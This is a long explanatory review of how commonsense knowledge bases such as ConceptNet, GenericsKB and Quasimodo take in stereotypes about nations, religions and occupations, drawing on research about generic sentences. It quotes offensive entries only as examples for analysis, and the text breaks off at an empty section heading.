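# Stereotypes about nations, religions and occupations in commonsense knowledge bases, and how they reach the models that use them

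## What commonsense knowledge bases say about nations, religions and occupations

A commonsense knowledge base is a collection of general statements about everyday things and people for software to use. Most of the statements are bland, such as "a dog has a tail", but some of those about nations, religions and occupations are insulting. ConceptNet, one of the most widely used collections, links "lawyer" to "dishonest" and lists brainwashing as a use for a church. GenericsKB, which consists mostly of sentences from the web, has one sentence that describes Chinese people as reclusive and another that calls lawyers a menace to society. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reported these examples in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, which they present as the first study to measure bias in the two collections. They suspected that the volunteers and web authors who wrote the entries had mixed their own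 prejudices with common sense. If so, software that uses such a collection as background knowledge would receive both.

People seldom write down what everybody knows, so a machine has trouble learning it from text. The Cyc project, which started in 1984, produced the first large database of such knowledge, according to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025). Encyclopedic databases do not supply it. Romero, Razniewski and colleagues (2019), in *Commonsense Properties from Query Logs and Question Answering Forums*, pointed out that Wikidata, the collaborative database that serves Wikipedia, held more than 400 million assertions at the time, but none that birds can fly or that elephants have trunks.

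An encyclopedic graph records facts about individuals, such as a singer's date of birth or a city's population, while a commonsense knowledge base records what is typical of a kind of thing. This difference matters when the entries describe groups of people. Anyone can check a named lawyer's disciplinary record, but the claim that lawyers are dishonest doesn't specify a person, place, date or proportion, so it is unclear what evidence would refute it.

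### Triples and sentences

Each statement in a knowledge base is called an assertion. ConceptNet stores each assertion as a triple of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, write the fact that a dog has a tail as (dog, HasA, tail). The relation must come from a fixed list of 36, which includes UsedFor, CapableOf, Causes and RelatedTo.

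The entry about lawyers is the triple (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest). RelatedTo is about the loosest relation on the list. It is symmetric and means only that two terms are connected in some way. ConceptNet's subjects and objects are also words and phrases, not people, so the entry could be defended as a fair record of how English speakers talk, given the number of jokes about lawyers. That defence doesn't work for (church, UsedFor, brain washing), because UsedFor makes a definite claim. It also does little to justify the lawyer triple once a developer turns it into a sentence for a model to learn from.

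A triple also doesn't record how many members of a group an assertion fits, or where and when it applies. ConceptNet's home page, *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, shows the full record for one assertion, that people use an example to explain something. The record gives the contributor's user name, the licence, the original wording and a numerical weight, but has no field for those details.

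In *GenericsKB*, Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (2020) collected whole sentences instead of triples. They wanted statements that a writer had thought worth making, and a sentence can include a qualification that a triple can't. Their record for "Most trees add one new ring for each year of growth" notes the word "most" separately and keeps the neighbouring sentences as context. But not every sentence includes a qualification. The one about Chinese people contains neither "most" nor "some", so it reads as a claim about all of them.

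Later designers combined the two forms. In CANDLE, a collection of statements about cultures by Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022), each entry links a sentence to a group and a topic such as food or clothing. Their paper, *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, argues that plain triples lose nuance and that language models can now use less structured text anyway. In CANDLE's successor, Mango, each entry has a concept, a culture and a statement, for instance (tipping; Japan; Not a common practice).

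An assertion's target group is the group it describes. This is usually clear for nations, religions and occupations, but an audit has to search for words, which don't always name a group. The word list that Mehrabi and colleagues used covers origin, gender, religion and profession, and it includes "church", an institution, and "sharia", a body of law. An insult to either may well reflect on believers, but it is not quite a statement about them.

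### The main collections

Seven collections supply most of the evidence on how commonsense knowledge bases portray these groups. ConceptNet, GenericsKB and Quasimodo (built by Romero and colleagues) aim to cover general knowledge of the everyday world. They include nations and professions because contributors, web authors and people typing questions into search engines happened to mention them.

The entries in the other four knowledge bases are cultural assertions, statements about what a particular group does, believes or values. In *StereoKG*, Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022) gathered questions and remarks about ten groups from social media. CANDLE draws on a large web crawl. In *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, write the assertions for Mango. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga,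 Liu and colleagues (2026) used the later GPT-4o to write those for their Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph. Its entries link one action to another, as in "if someone gives a gift, they get thanked", and chains of them describe a custom step by step.

| Resource | Source material | Size | Groups covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet 5.5 (2017) | Volunteers' statements, online games, Wiktionary, WordNet and other reference works | 21 million links between 8 million terms | No fixed list |
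| Quasimodo (2019) | Search-engine suggestions and question forums | 2.26 million properties of 80,000 concepts | No fixed list |
| GenericsKB (2020) | 1.7 billion sentences, nearly all from a web crawl | 3.4 million sentences; a "Best" subset of 1 million | No fixed list |
| StereoKG (2022) | Reddit and Twitter | 4,722 entries | 5 nationalities, 5 religious groups (atheists among them) |
| CANDLE (2022) | C4, a large web crawl | 1.1 million assertions in 60,000 clusters | 386 places, religions and occupations |
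| Mango (2024) | GPT-3.5 | 167,000 assertions | About 11,000 "cultures", including countries, regions, religions and ethnic groups |
| Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph (2026) | GPT-4o | 37,363 assertions in English, 16,709 in native languages | China, Egypt, England, Indonesia, Japan |

Reported sizes for ConceptNet are hard to compare because they count different things. Its 21 million links include translations and word forms in dozens of languages. Romero and colleagues counted about 1.3 million English assertions, excluding relations such as synonymy. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues also excluded RelatedTo and counted about one million, which leaves out the triple about lawyers. Any percentage of "biased entries in ConceptNet" depends heavily on which of these totals it uses.

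The seven collections are also not independent of one another. The "Best" subset of GenericsKB contains short sentences generated from ConceptNet triples. Mango's starting concepts came from ConceptNet and CANDLE, and its first 286 cultures (272 places and 14 religions) came from CANDLE. If two of these collections agree about a group, the agreement may simply come from a shared source.

The builders disagreed about whether to include stereotypes. Deshpande and colleagues wanted them, and treated "stereotype" and "cultural attribute" as interchangeable terms because they found the boundary between the two too unclear to draw. CANDLE's makers complained that Deshpande and colleagues' method, without proper filtering, let in many noisy and inappropriate assertions. Mango's makers aimed to avoid "undue stereotypes".

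Romero and colleagues had earlier treated the problem mainly as noise. Their examples of odd entries in existing collections included (engineer, has_property, conservative) and a triple that locates bananas in a monkey's hand. They also noted that WebChild, which has 18 million assertions according to NYU's *Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, describes engineers as conservative, cool, qualified, hard and vital. They objected that such properties are possible but not typical, and did not consider whether the description was fair to engineers.

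### What developers use them for

A downstream model is a model that developers train on a knowledge base, or to which they give its assertions while it is answering.

Training is the older way for knowledge bases to reach language models. COMeT, which writes new triples, began as a small GPT language model from 2018 that its makers trained further on ConceptNet. *ConceptNet in Context* (Speer, 2020) describes this as using ConceptNet as a training set instead of a knowledge resource. Other researchers trained a story generator on ConceptNet, and Deshpande and colleagues trained a model on StereoKG, hoping to improve hate speech detection. ConceptNet's developers used the graph to adjust word vectors, the lists of numbers that programs use to represent meaning.

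The other route is to supply assertions with the question, without changing the model. CANDLE's developers give an example from a conversation with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The user was in China, and the bot's replies about dragons and espresso did not account for the fact that dragons are viewed positively there and espresso is hard to find. When given some assertions about East Asia, the model gave replies that suited the place. Mango's developers tried a similar method for conversations between people of different cultures, and Tonga and colleagues used their graph to help smaller models with cultural reasoning and storytelling.

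From the start, these knowledge bases improved results on some tests but not others. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, a system scored 0.678 when it searched the million best GenericsKB sentences and 0.660 when it searched a general collection of 17 million. Speer acknowledged that ConceptNet had brought no improvement on the same test. ConceptNet did help the winning entry in a 2018 story-understanding contest, but none of the top three systems in a similar contest a year later used outside knowledge.

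Language models have since absorbed a great deal of common sense from their training text, so the case for separate collections now rests more on developers being able to inspect them than on gaps in what models know. Nguyen and colleagues, writing about Mango, argue that nobody can tell which piece of knowledge inside a model shaped an answer, whereas people can read a list of assertions. The argument is reasonable, and it applies to stereotypes too, because a person can at least find and delete an offensive entry in a list.

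### Whether ConceptNet is still alive

Much of the research on stereotypes in these collections concerns ConceptNet, whose development appears to have stopped, or nearly so. Version 5.8 came out in May 2020. In the last post on the project's blog, Speer (2021) announced a departure from Luminoso, the company where the work was done, and added that "ConceptNet will continue". As of September 2024, the main code repository had not been updated since January 2023.

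Researchers have continued to use ConceptNet nonetheless. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) tested language models on pairs of parts and wholes taken from it. *Matching Tasks with Industry Groups for Augmenting Commonsense Knowledge* (2025) used it as the standard of comparison for a new set of triples about what companies in different industries do. In September 2026, *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), a study of how to judge whether one sentence follows from another, still used it as its knowledge base. These research uses are not evidence that ConceptNet is part of any current commercial product.

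The industry study and the 2026 study both used ConceptNet 5.7, the version that Mehrabi and colleagues audited. That version lacks a filter that Speer added in 5.8 against offensive word associations from Wiktionary. A dictionary entry can define a slur and also warn the reader about it, but ConceptNet kept only the link between the words, so a search for an ordinary word could bring up a list of hateful synonyms. The filter would probably not have caught the lawyer triple, since neither "lawyer" nor "dishonest" is a slur.

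### Kinds of harm, and three separate questions

A database entry harms people only when it is used, and the harm can be allocational or representational. Allocational harm arises from how jobs, loans or services are distributed, as when a bank's software turns down applicants from one religion. Representational harm arises from how a group is portrayed or left out. Mehrabi and colleagues use an earlier definition, under which it occurs "when systems reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity". It includes stereotyping, denigration and underrepresentation, where a group hardly appears at all. A program that writes that Mexicans cause poverty does representational harm even if no Mexican is denied a loan because of it. The 2021 audit measured only representational harm.

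Mehrabi and colleagues also count praise as overgeneralisation. They treat "British people are brilliant" the same way as an insult, because both ascribe a trait to everyone in the group. This fits somewhat awkwardly with a definition that includes subordination, since it is hard to see how the sentence subordinates the British. The better argument for counting praise is probably that if one nation receives compliments and another receives insults, the pattern ranks one above the other.

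Discussions of the subject often conflate whether a resource contains stereotypes with whether a model that uses it produces them. Researchers can answer the first question by reading the resource's entries, if they roughly agree on what a stereotype is. To answer the second, they have to prompt the model and read its output. The answers can differ, because a model may not repeat a stereotype from the resource, or may produce a slander that appears nowhere in it.

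It is harder to establish whether the resource caused the model's output. The triples that Mehrabi and colleagues obtained from COMeT included (muslim, Causes, terrorism) and (mexican, Causes, poverty). COMeT was trained on ConceptNet, which contains hostile entries, but it was built on a GPT model that had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text and could have picked up both associations there. To tell the sources apart, a researcher has to keep the model the same and change the resource. Mehrabi and colleagues took a step in this direction when they retrained COMeT on a version of ConceptNet without the triples that their classifiers had marked as favourable or unfavourable.

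The problem is worse with Mango and the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph, because a language model wrote their assertions. If a developer gives a chatbot Mango's entries on a country and the chatbot then repeats a cliché about that country's people, the cliché may have come from the entries or equally from the chatbot's own training text. That text probably overlaps with the training text of GPT-3.5, which wrote the entries.

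## When a general statement about a group is a stereotype

Useful facts about a country and clichés about it tend to take the same grammatical form. "Germans like beer", for example, contains no "all", "most" or "some". Linguists call such sentences generics. In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) define them as sentences that attribute a feature to members of a category without specifying how many have it, such as "Belgians love fries".

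A stereotype is a widely shared generalisation that ascribes a trait to people because they belong to a group. Many generics, which are general statements without a quantity, are not stereotypes ("dogs have tails"), and a stereotype can include a quantity ("most lawyers are dishonest"). However, generics and stereotypes are hard to distinguish in commonsense knowledge bases, because nearly every entry is a generic or becomes one when a developer writes a triple out as a sentence.

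### Why "birds fly" survives the penguin

A single boy who ignores trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks". He does not disprove "Boys play with trucks", as *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* points out. How many exceptions a generic can survive depends on the sentence. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* gives a range from none to 99%, and cites an experiment in which adults usually accepted generics of all these kinds:

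| Example | Exceptions | How often adults accepted generics of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ants are insects | None | 90% |
| Tigers have stripes | A few abnormal cases | 96% |
| Ducks lay eggs | About half | 85% |
| Sharks attack people | About 99% | 77% |

No fixed percentage explains which general statements sound true. Saul (2017), in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, says that around 70% of books are paperbacks, yet "books are paperbacks" sounds false. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, note that "ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" does not, although more ducks are female than lay eggs.

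Some linguists propose that a generic covers all the normal members of a category, so penguins don't count against "birds fly". On its own, this doesn't explain why "birds lay eggs" is true, since male birds are normal but don't lay eggs. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* describes the usual solution, which is to apply the rule only to a relevant subset, such as mature females.

Other generics are comparisons. People who accept "Bulgarians are good weightlifters" believe that good weightlifters are more common in Bulgaria than in other countries, not that most Bulgarians lift weights well, as Tasimi, Gelman and colleagues explain in *Differences in the evaluation of generic statements about human and non-human categories*. Many sentences about nations probably work this way, and people easily forget the comparison when they apply such a sentence to a particular person.

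### Dangerous traits

Fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, but "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" strikes most people as true. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie used this example in *Generics and the Structure of the Mind* (2007). She later gave an evolutionary explanation, which Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues quote in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, a critical review of the research. In her account, it was too dangerous for our ancestors to count tiger attacks before deciding that tigers eat people, so people generalise from very few cases when a trait is dangerous or appalling.

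In *The original sin of cognition*, Leslie extended the idea to prejudice. After a terrorist attack, some people generalise from a handful of attackers to everyone of the same religion. *Philosophy Tag* (2015), a summary on the philosophy site Daily Nous, describes this as a bad version of a respectable habit that is useful when people generalise about mosquitoes.

Danger alone doesn't make people accept a generalisation, though. Saul cites a report of an office chair that exploded and killed someone. She observes that such news doesn't lead people to accept "office chairs explode", whereas one attack by a Muslim might well lead them to accept "Muslims are terrorists". The difference probably lies in what people assume about the rest of the category. Research that Cella and colleagues review suggests that people take "ticks carry Lyme disease" to mean that all ticks are disposed to carry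 it, even if few do. Someone who accepts "Muslims are terrorists" in the same way must already suppose that other Muslims have some hidden leaning towards violence. In that case, the prejudice is partly a cause of the generalisation as well as a result of it.

Experiments with invented groups only partly support Leslie. Tasimi and colleagues told 400 adults about tools or people called "krens", and said that somewhere between 10% and 100% of them were dangerous, or wonderful. Participants then rated how true it was that krens are dangerous, or wonderful, on a scale from 1 to 7. For tools, the average was 4.69 for "dangerous" and 3.86 for "wonderful". For people, it was 4.29 and 4.07, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers repeated the test with 800 adults, comparing people with "things" and "dangerous" with "helpful", and again found a statistically significant difference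 only for the things.

Cella and colleagues found that people were no more willing to accept a generic about humans or animals when the trait it described was dangerous. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, did find an effect of danger, but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated it. These results suggest that people's readiness to believe "Muslims are terrorists" depends a good deal on what they have already heard about Muslims. They don't show that people are fair to real minorities, because participants had no existing prejudice against invented groups such as krens.

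### Weak evidence, sweeping conclusions

People also infer a higher percentage from a generic than they require to accept it as true. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman showed this in 2010 with invented animals. Some participants read a sentence such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Others learned that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches had purple feathers and judged whether the same sentence was true. The percentages at which people answered "true" averaged about 69%, while those given only the sentence estimated about 96%, according to Neufeld and colleagues. With "most" in the sentence, the two figures were almost the same, 77% and 78%.

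Cella and colleagues ran similar tests with generics about groups of people, in four studies with 665 American adults in all. The gap was about as large for islanders as for animals. This is a little surprising, because other participants, who saw no generic, expected people to differ from one another more than animals do. In one study, when only 10% of the group had the trait, participants were also 17 percentage points more likely to accept a generic about people than one about animals.

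The 69% figure is the average of the percentages at which people answered "true", not the lowest percentage they require. Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal point out in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations* that someone who answers "true" at every level from 10% to 90% gets an average of 50%, although 10% was enough. The same method put "most" at 77%, though the word strictly means anything over half. Reuter and colleagues instead asked one group for the lowest percentage that would make a sentence true and another group for the percentage it implied.

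Statements with "most", "some", "usually" and "typically" all showed a gap of around ten points. For generics, the gap was not statistically significant in a study of 114 participants that used ordinary traits, but it was significant in a study of 104 participants that used dangerous traits. So people do read more into general statements than the statements strictly require, but this isn't limited to generics, and the original 27-point gap is probably an overestimate.

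Someone who knows that 52% of lorches have blue feathers could truthfully say "most", but "roughly half" would give listeners a more accurate idea. *Generics and Quantified Generalizations* found that cooperative speakers usually chose the sentence whose implied percentage was closest to the real one. When speakers and listeners had conflicting interests, many speakers chose a sentence that was true but likely to mislead.

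A knowledge base of triples lacks this safeguard. A volunteer who has met two or three dishonest lawyers can't enter "a few lawyers", and a developer who later reads the entry can't question the volunteer. If people read database entries the way they read sentences about lorches, they will take an entry based on a few cases as a description of nearly everyone. Hostile authors make this worse, since a collection built from web text includes their sentences too.

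A claim also seems to apply more widely when it leaves out the date and place. Participants in *Generics in science communication* took generics to apply more widely than claims in the past tense, though they found the generics less credible. An old survey finding about one city's restaurants therefore seems to cover much more once someone rewrites it as "people there do not tip". ConceptNet's records also don't show what a contributor based an assertion on, so a joke can look like a survey finding.

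### Whether an accurate generalisation can be a stereotype

On one view, a generalisation supported by good statistics is knowledge. Knowing that few people tip in Japan helps a traveller, and it would be odd to withhold the fact because a few people do. The psychologist Lee Jussim goes further, arguing that many common stereotypes match measured differences between groups fairly well.

The claim is weakest for national character. In 2005 Antonio Terracciano and colleagues compared people's descriptions of a typical compatriot in 49 cultures with average personality test scores in those cultures, and found almost no match. Critics of such tests reply that people may rate themselves against others in their own country, which would hide real differences between countries.

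Knowing the correct percentage may not stop a person from judging by the stereotype. Hammond and Cimpian (2017), cited by Reuter and colleagues, found that generic beliefs about groups predict social judgments better than statistical beliefs do. Accurate figures can also mislead when someone applies them in a new setting, a problem the Cambridge philosopher Jessie Munton discusses in an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea. For example, a true figure for lawyers in one city in the 1990s is poor evidence about a lawyer somewhere else today.

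Leslie and the philosopher Sally Haslanger see a problem in the generic form itself. Haslanger's example is "women are submissive", which suggests that submissiveness is part of women's nature rather than a result of how others treat them. Psychologists call the belief in such an inner nature essentialism. In an example from Wodak and Leslie, a father explains the maid's absence to his children with a generic about black people being unreliable, so they learn a supposed fact about a race instead of the reason she missed work.

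Experimental evidence supports this view. In a 2012 study that Neufeld and colleagues describe, Rhodes and colleagues gave adults and young children a picture book about invented people called Zarpies. Some copies used generics ("Zarpies sleep in tall trees") and others used sentences about individuals ("This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees"). Those given the generics gave more essentialist answers to questions such as whether an adopted Zarpie would take after its birth mother.

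That comparison did not test whether "most Zarpies" would have the same effect. Hoicka and colleagues did in 2021, and found that generics and sentences with "most" both led people to expect the trait in a new Zarpie, but neither made them more essentialist. Noyes and Keil had found in 2019 that generics about biology, such as "men grow beards", suggested an inner nature, while generics about culture, such as "Jews believe eating pork is wrong", did not reliably do so. Saul adds that a sentence can insult a whole group without being generic. A listener who hears "My friend has a friend who's Asian and he's abusive to his wife" may wonder why the speaker mentioned that the man was Asian.

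The form alone therefore seems to do less damage than Leslie and Haslanger feared, and the content and context matter more. This is fairly reassuring about entries on food or manners, but less so about entries on character, because a bare triple supplies no context. In a 2020 study, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo told adults about an invented immigrant group and found that a few cues were enough to make people explain a trait by the group's circumstances. Without the cues, people more often explained it by what the immigrants were like.

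There is also a moral objection to stereotypes. The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief about someone can wrong that person even when the evidence supports it. An honest lawyer can fairly complain if a new client assumes she is dishonest, even if surveys support the generalization about lawyers. The usual reply is that everyone has to rely on group averages in daily life, and that it is hard to blame people for following the evidence. This reply is strongest when people can go on to learn about the individual, which a program given only the word "lawyer" can't do.

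In StereoKG, Deshpande and colleagues treated cultural knowledge and stereotypes as interchangeable. They had three students, one German, one Indian and one Iranian, rate 100 of the entries. The raters agreed only 59% of the time on whether an entry counted as a stereotype or cultural knowledge at all, and 39% of the time on how much they believed it. Deshpande and colleagues called for future work to separate cultural facts, which language models should represent, from "stigmatizing stereotypes", which they should not. That may not be possible for every entry, because a statement can be both accurate and stigmatising.

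### Four assertions

"Tipping is not common in Japan" is the easiest case to classify. It could go out of date, but it is cultural knowledge and not a stereotype. It describes a practice, which anyone can check by asking waiters, and ascribes no trait to Japanese people. Noyes and Keil's results suggest that readers are unlikely to infer an inborn trait from it. It also indicates roughly how common the practice is, which most entries don't do.

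"Germans are disciplined" is a stereotype, even though it looks just as harmless and is a compliment, because it ascribes a character trait to people for being German. "Disciplined" is among the words most closely associated with Germans in StereoKG. The sentence would be a stereotype whether or not the average German did well on a test of discipline, and it is hard to say what that test would be. Like the sentence about Bulgarian weightlifters, it probably means "more disciplined than other people", but the comparison group is missing from the entry.

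None of these positions gives a reason to defend (muslim, Causes, terrorism), a triple generated by a model trained on ConceptNet. Only a tiny minority of Muslims have anything to do with terrorism, so the triple is false as a statistical claim. Adding "some" wouldn't make it true, because the relation Causes would still present terrorism as a result of being Muslim. The triple also closely fits Leslie's account of prejudice, because it turns the crimes of a few people into a claim about a faith.

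"Lawyers are dishonest" is also a stereotype, but the facts behind it are less clear. Disciplinary records include only the lawyers who were caught, and opinion polls measure reputation. Perhaps lawyers do argue for their clients whatever they privately think, which can look like dishonesty to the other side in court, but the stereotype treats this feature of the job as a trait of the people who do it.

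### Whether it matters that people choose their jobs

People usually choose their occupation and can leave it, but hardly anyone chooses their nationality. Religion is in between because people can convert, but many are born into a faith and would lose their family or their safety by leaving. This is some reason to worry less about insults to lawyers, since few people think anyone is born a lawyer, and a general statement about lawyers is therefore less likely to suggest that they have a fixed nature.

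Some generalisations about occupations are also more reliable because people choose their occupations and are selected for them. Fire services test recruits for fitness, so "firefighters are fit" has a basis that "Germans are disciplined" lacks. "Lawyers are dishonest" has no such basis, because law schools don't select for dishonesty and lawyers can be punished for it under professional rules.

An occupation's status probably matters more than whether people chose it, because representational harm involves subordination. Maids are often a subordinate group, while lawyers in most countries are not. Many people become maids because they have few alternatives, and in many places most maids are women, migrants or members of one ethnic group. An entry that called maids unreliable would nominally describe an occupation, but many readers would take it to be about those groups.

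## How volunteers, web pages and search questions bring stereotypes in

Of ConceptNet, GenericsKB, Quasimodo and StereoKG, only StereoKG was designed to collect stereotypes. The other three were meant to collect ordinary knowledge, but they picked up stereotypes too, because their methods treated what many people say as a sign of what is true, and many people repeat stereotypes.

### Volunteers, games and dictionaries

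The oldest part of ConceptNet comes from Open Mind Common Sense, a website that began collecting statements from the public in 2000. Singh (2002), in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, reasoned that every ordinary person has the common sense that machines lack, so researchers could ask the public for it. By then, about 8,000 people had entered some 400,000 items. Havasi, Speer and Alonso, in *ConceptNet 3*, later counted 14,000 registered contributors in English and more than 700,000 items.

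The site offered about 25 activities. In some, volunteers wrote freely, for instance after reading that Bob had a cold and went to the doctor. In others, they completed a sentence such as "A hammer is for ____" or "The effect of eating a sandwich is ____". About 19,000 of the items that Singh analysed, or 4.8%, were properties of people.

A program then compared each sentence with a list of patterns. A sentence of the form "X is used for Y" became a UsedFor triple, and if the program couldn't identify the relation, it recorded only that the two terms were connected. One sentence could yield several entries. The 2004 version, described in *ConceptNet* (Liu and Singh, 2004), had 1.6 million assertions from 700,000 sentences. The process treats a church the same way as a hammer, so if a volunteer types "brain washing" as the use of a church, the result is a well-formed triple.

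The main check was a score, which started at 1 for each statement and rose by a point whenever another person independently entered the same thing. Users could also vote a statement up or down by a point, but most of the points came from repetition. The highest-scoring statement in English was "Dogs are a kind of animal", which 101 people entered. The site ignored statements with scores of zero or below, such as "A garage is for asdfghjkl", when it looked for analogies between concepts. This scoring is good at catching nonsense but poor at catching common prejudices, because everyone who shares a prejudice can add a point.

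The analogies could also spread a claim from one group to another. If two concepts appeared in many similar statements, the site asked volunteers whether something recorded about one was also true of the other. A remark about one profession could therefore become a question about a similar one, although a volunteer still had to agree that the remark applied.

In 2002, judges rated a sample of the statements. They considered three quarters largely true and 84% common enough for someone to know by high school. The second test favours familiar claims, including stereotypes many teenagers have heard, such as that lawyers are dishonest.

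Volunteers' statements are now a small part of ConceptNet. Speer and colleagues report that 18.1 million of the 21 million links in version 5.5 come from Wiktionary, a dictionary anyone can edit. The other sources include expert-built resources such as WordNet and OpenCyc, a Japanese dictionary, and facts that DBpedia extracts from Wikipedia. Two online games, Verbosity in English and nadya.jp in Japanese, supplied what ConceptNet's home page calls people's intuitive word associations. Intuitive associations can be unfair, so these games are an obvious way for stereotypes to get in. The triple that relates lawyers to dishonesty could have come from a game, a dictionary definition or a volunteer's sentence.

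ConceptNet's developers removed some material by hand. According to the release notes for version 5.8, they had filtered out bad answers from Verbosity and the work of a few "particularly unhelpful contributors" before they added the filter for slurs. The developer who checked the new filter could check it only in English, but ConceptNet has at least 10,000 terms in each of 83 languages.

### Sentences from university websites

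*Volunteers Created the Web*, a 2005 paper, proposed collecting common sense from web pages without asking anybody for it. It treats the people who wrote them as volunteers who contributed their knowledge without intending to. GenericsKB takes much the same approach. Nearly all of its source text comes from a 2001 crawl of .edu websites, most of which belong to American colleges and universities. GenericsKB was released in 2020, so it largely consists of claims that people put online two decades earlier.

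Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues first removed computer code, foreign-language text and other unwanted material, which reduced 1.7 billion sentences to 513 million. They then applied 27 rules to find general statements that make sense on their own. For example, they looked for sentences that start with a plain plural, such as "Dogs are", and excluded those containing "he" or "she", because the pronoun probably refers to someone in an earlier sentence. About 3.4 million sentences passed.

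Some of these rules exclude words that careful writers use. A sentence can start with "some" or "all", but it can't contain a negation, a digit, or a modal verb such as "could" or "would". "Lawyers are dishonest" passes, but "Lawyers are not dishonest" and "Lawyers would be foolish to lie in court" fail. This probably does little damage to what is collected about trees, since few people spread false rumours about them. But when the sentences are about people, the rules can let in a slander while keeping out a flat denial of it.

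In the last step, the researchers scored the sentences for quality. Crowd workers labelled 10,000 of them according to whether each expressed a useful, general truth. The researchers told the workers to reject subjective statements and statements about people or companies, such as "Apple makes lots of iPhones". Two workers judged each sentence, and they agreed 70% of the time. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels. It was right on 83% of the held-out test sentences, and they used its scores to choose the "Best" subset.

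Despite the instruction about people, Mehrabi and colleagues found around 30,000 sentences in the "Best" subset whose topic was a social group on their word list. Nobody asked the workers to look for prejudice, and they may have taken the example about Apple to mean that only named people and companies were off limits.

Two annotators later checked 100 sentences from the "Best" subset and judged 85% of them to be useful general truths. If that share holds for all 774,621 sentences that came from the source text, about 116,000 of them are not useful general truths. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues list a joke among the unwanted sentences, one that defines democracy as four wolves and a lamb voting on lunch, so the filter would probably let through a joke about lawyers too.

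### From a question to an assertion

Romero and colleagues looked for common sense in the questions people type into search engines. Someone who asks "Why do dogs bark?" evidently believes that dogs bark, even if they would never write it down. Search companies have large records of such questions but don't share them, so the researchers sampled the records through auto-completion, the feature that suggests how to finish a search.

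A program entered "why do cats" and saved the search suggestions, which included "why do cats purr" and "why do cats hate water". It then tried "why do cats a", "why do cats b" and so on through the alphabet, adding letters until fewer than five suggestions appeared. Together with other subjects and openings such as "how does" and "why is", this produced 11,603,121 questions, although elsewhere the paper gives a figure of about 13 million from Google alone. Question forums such as Reddit and Answers.com added about 6.6 million, but Google's suggestions still accounted for three quarters of the candidate triples.

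Simple rules turn each question into a statement by deleting the question word and rearranging the rest, so "why do cats purr" becomes "cats purr". Other programs then extract triples and clean them. The steps are easier to see in a question with an object, and they work in the same way for a question about people, such as the invented one in the right-hand column:

| Stage | Cats | Germans |
|---|---|---|
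| Question | why do cats hate water | why are germans so serious |
| Statement | cats hate water | germans are so serious |
| Cleaned triple | (cat, hate, water) | (german, be, serious) |

The cleaning deletes "so", the only hint that the questioner might be exaggerating. It moves negations and words such as "sometimes" into a separate field, so a developer who reads only the triple will miss them. It also removes any subject that isn't on a list of about 120,000 terms, along with a few odd objects such as "xbox". About 2.3 million triples remain.

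Linguists say that a "why" question presupposes its claim. "Why are Germans so serious?" takes the seriousness for granted. In conversation, a listener can object that Germans aren't so serious, but Quasimodo's method doesn't use the replies. The researchers searched forums by title, so a thread could supply an assertion even if everyone who answered it disagreed. The method also doesn't account for why someone asked. A German who is tired of the cliché and wonders where it came from may type the same words as someone who believes it.

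Romero and colleagues then looked for corroboration. They checked whether the predicate and object appeared close together in the Wikipedia article on the subject. They also counted how many of Google's top 100 result snippets contained all three parts of the triple, and consulted Google Books, image tags and picture captions. They labelled 700 triples by hand and trained a classifier to combine these signals into a plausibility score. Of the triples the classifier accepted, 61% were good. However, the researchers set no minimum score, so poorly corroborated triples were ranked lower but not removed.

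For ranking, they calculated two further scores. If π is the plausibility score, then for (lawyer, be, dishonest):

- typicality = π for this triple ÷ the sum of π over all triples about lawyers
- saliency = π for this triple ÷ the sum of π over all triples that call anyone or anything dishonest

Suppose the triple saying that lawyers are dishonest has a plausibility of 0.5, the plausibilities of all triples about lawyers add up to 20, and those of all triples about being dishonest add up to 1. Its typicality is 0.025 and its saliency is 0.5. "Typicality" here measures how much of the talk about lawyers concerns dishonesty. Saliency is high when people say something about one group and seldom about others, as is usual with stereotypes. Neither figure depends on how many lawyers are dishonest.

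Crowd workers rated the highest-ranked triples for 50 occupations and 50 animals on whether they made sense, were typical and were salient. A salient property was one that people would spontaneously name among the subject's most important traits. By that standard, workers could give dishonesty a high rating for lawyers without considering whether the claim was fair.

Finally, the researchers grouped similar statements, such as "hamsters are cute" and "hamsters are cute pets". They put about a million of the better-scoring triples in a table with a row for each subject-object pair and a column for each predicate, then used a matrix method to find rows and columns that belonged together. One group links students and classes to "misbehave in", "sleep in" and "be bored in", but also to "be prepared for". Grouping makes the collection easier to browse but doesn't remove unfair statements.

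A larger version from 2021 has a separate set of statements that mention one of 112 countries or its inhabitants. It contains 87,024 "positive" statements and 2,360 "negative" ones. These labels refer to grammar, so "Germans are rude" would count as positive and "Germans are not rude" as negative.

### What search engines suggest and what they hide

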